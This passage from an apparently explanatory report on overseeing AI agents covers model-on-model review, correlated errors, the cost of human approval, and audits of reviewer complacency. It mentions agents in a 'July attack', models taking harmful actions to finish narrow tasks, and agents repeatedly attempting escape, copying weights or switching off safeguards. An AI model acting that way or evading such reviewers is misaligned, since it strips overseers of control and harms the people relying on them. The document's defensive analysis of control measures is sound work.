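Copies of the same model are particularly weak checks on each other. They learned from the same data, so a misleading document or a flaw in training is likely to affect both. In the earlier calculation, two people who shared a tenth of their causes of failure failed together about once in 10,000 actions. If two copies shared nine tenths, they would fail together about nine times in 10,000, hardly better than the ten expected from one agent. Giving the reviewer different instructions, such as to look for harm rather than complete the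 task, should help, although the reviewer is still the same model.

Martin and Mercer recommend using models from different vendors to check each other. This should reduce shared failures, though perhaps not by much. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part in the July attack, and Anthropic's models had separately shown a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Models from different companies may have similar faults because the companies train them in similar ways. Sending internal requests to a competitor's model could also expose secrets, unless the developer runs that model on its own machines.

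A developer could measure how much two models' errors overlap by planting harmful requests and recording which ones each model misses. Suppose each model misses 100 of 2,000. If their errors were independent, they would both miss only about five of the requests. If they both miss the same 60, the second model catches only 40 of the 100 that the first misses. The result would apply only to the kinds of harm that the testers thought to plant.

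OpenAI offers AI review in its coding product. When an agent wants to take an action that needs elevated permissions, another model examines the action first and blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs that OpenAI tested. This is encouraging, but catching most dangerous actions may not be enough against an agent that keeps trying. If a reviewer catches 90 percent of them and an agent makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 88 percent. If the first refusal ends the task, that chance falls to 10 percent, because only the first attempt can succeed. Anthropic's decision to end the task when its software detects an escape attempt is therefore as important as the software's accuracy.

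For now, an AI reviewer is better suited to refusing actions than to approving critical ones. A mistaken refusal loses time but a person can reconsider it, whereas nobody can undo the damage if the AI wrongly approves a copy of the weights. An AI reviewer should therefore screen requests before they reach the human approver, who would still have to consent to any critical action. The approver should not be the employee who gave the agent its task, because one person would then control both the request and the approval.

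### How many requests can people review?

Human approval is practical only if agents rarely need it. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer runs 30,000 agents, each agent makes one request a day, and a person needs five minutes to review each request.

| | All requests | One in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed each day | 30,000 | 30 |
| Reviewer-hours each day | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| Full-time reviewers, at eight hours a day | about 313 | less than one |

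Reviewing every request would cost $220,000 a day at the $88 an hour used earlier for the invented nuclear plant, while reviewing one in 1,000 would cost $220. An AI company would pay its reviewers more, but the ratio would be the same. The company could also afford to spend an hour on each of the 30 critical requests, which would take fewer than four full-time reviewers.

Someone must still decide which requests are critical. If an AI model sorted them and missed a tenth of the critical ones, three a day would go through without human review. If it also wrongly marked 1 percent of ordinary requests as critical, reviewers would spend 25 hours reading about 300 unnecessary requests. It would be safer to attach the approval requirement to the permission itself, so that any command that copies a complete set of weights or switches off a safeguard would need human approval, whatever reason the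 agent gave. This works for the rare and clearly defined actions in the earlier table, but not for a harmful change hidden in ordinary code.

Code puts the heaviest load on human reviewers. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position can hire more reviewers, slow its agents down, or let people review less carefully. Less careful review is probably the most likely outcome, because it can happen without anyone deciding on it.

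Anthropic had a similar problem when it reviewed its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Automated checks flagged possible faults, and a person had to judge each one. By spring 2026 faults were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. Even so, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than necessary. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened, or whether the reviewers were careless or had too little information. The guards at Y-12 had also learned to discount alarms, after a new system produced too many false ones.

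A developer could check whether reviewers approve requests out of habit by mixing in a few harmless test requests that should be rejected. If reviewers approved many of them, the developer would know that the check had become a formality. Reviewers would know that tests existed but not which requests were tests, so the results would be more realistic than those of an announced exercise. With 30 real requests a day, adding one test a day would take five minutes of a reviewer's time.
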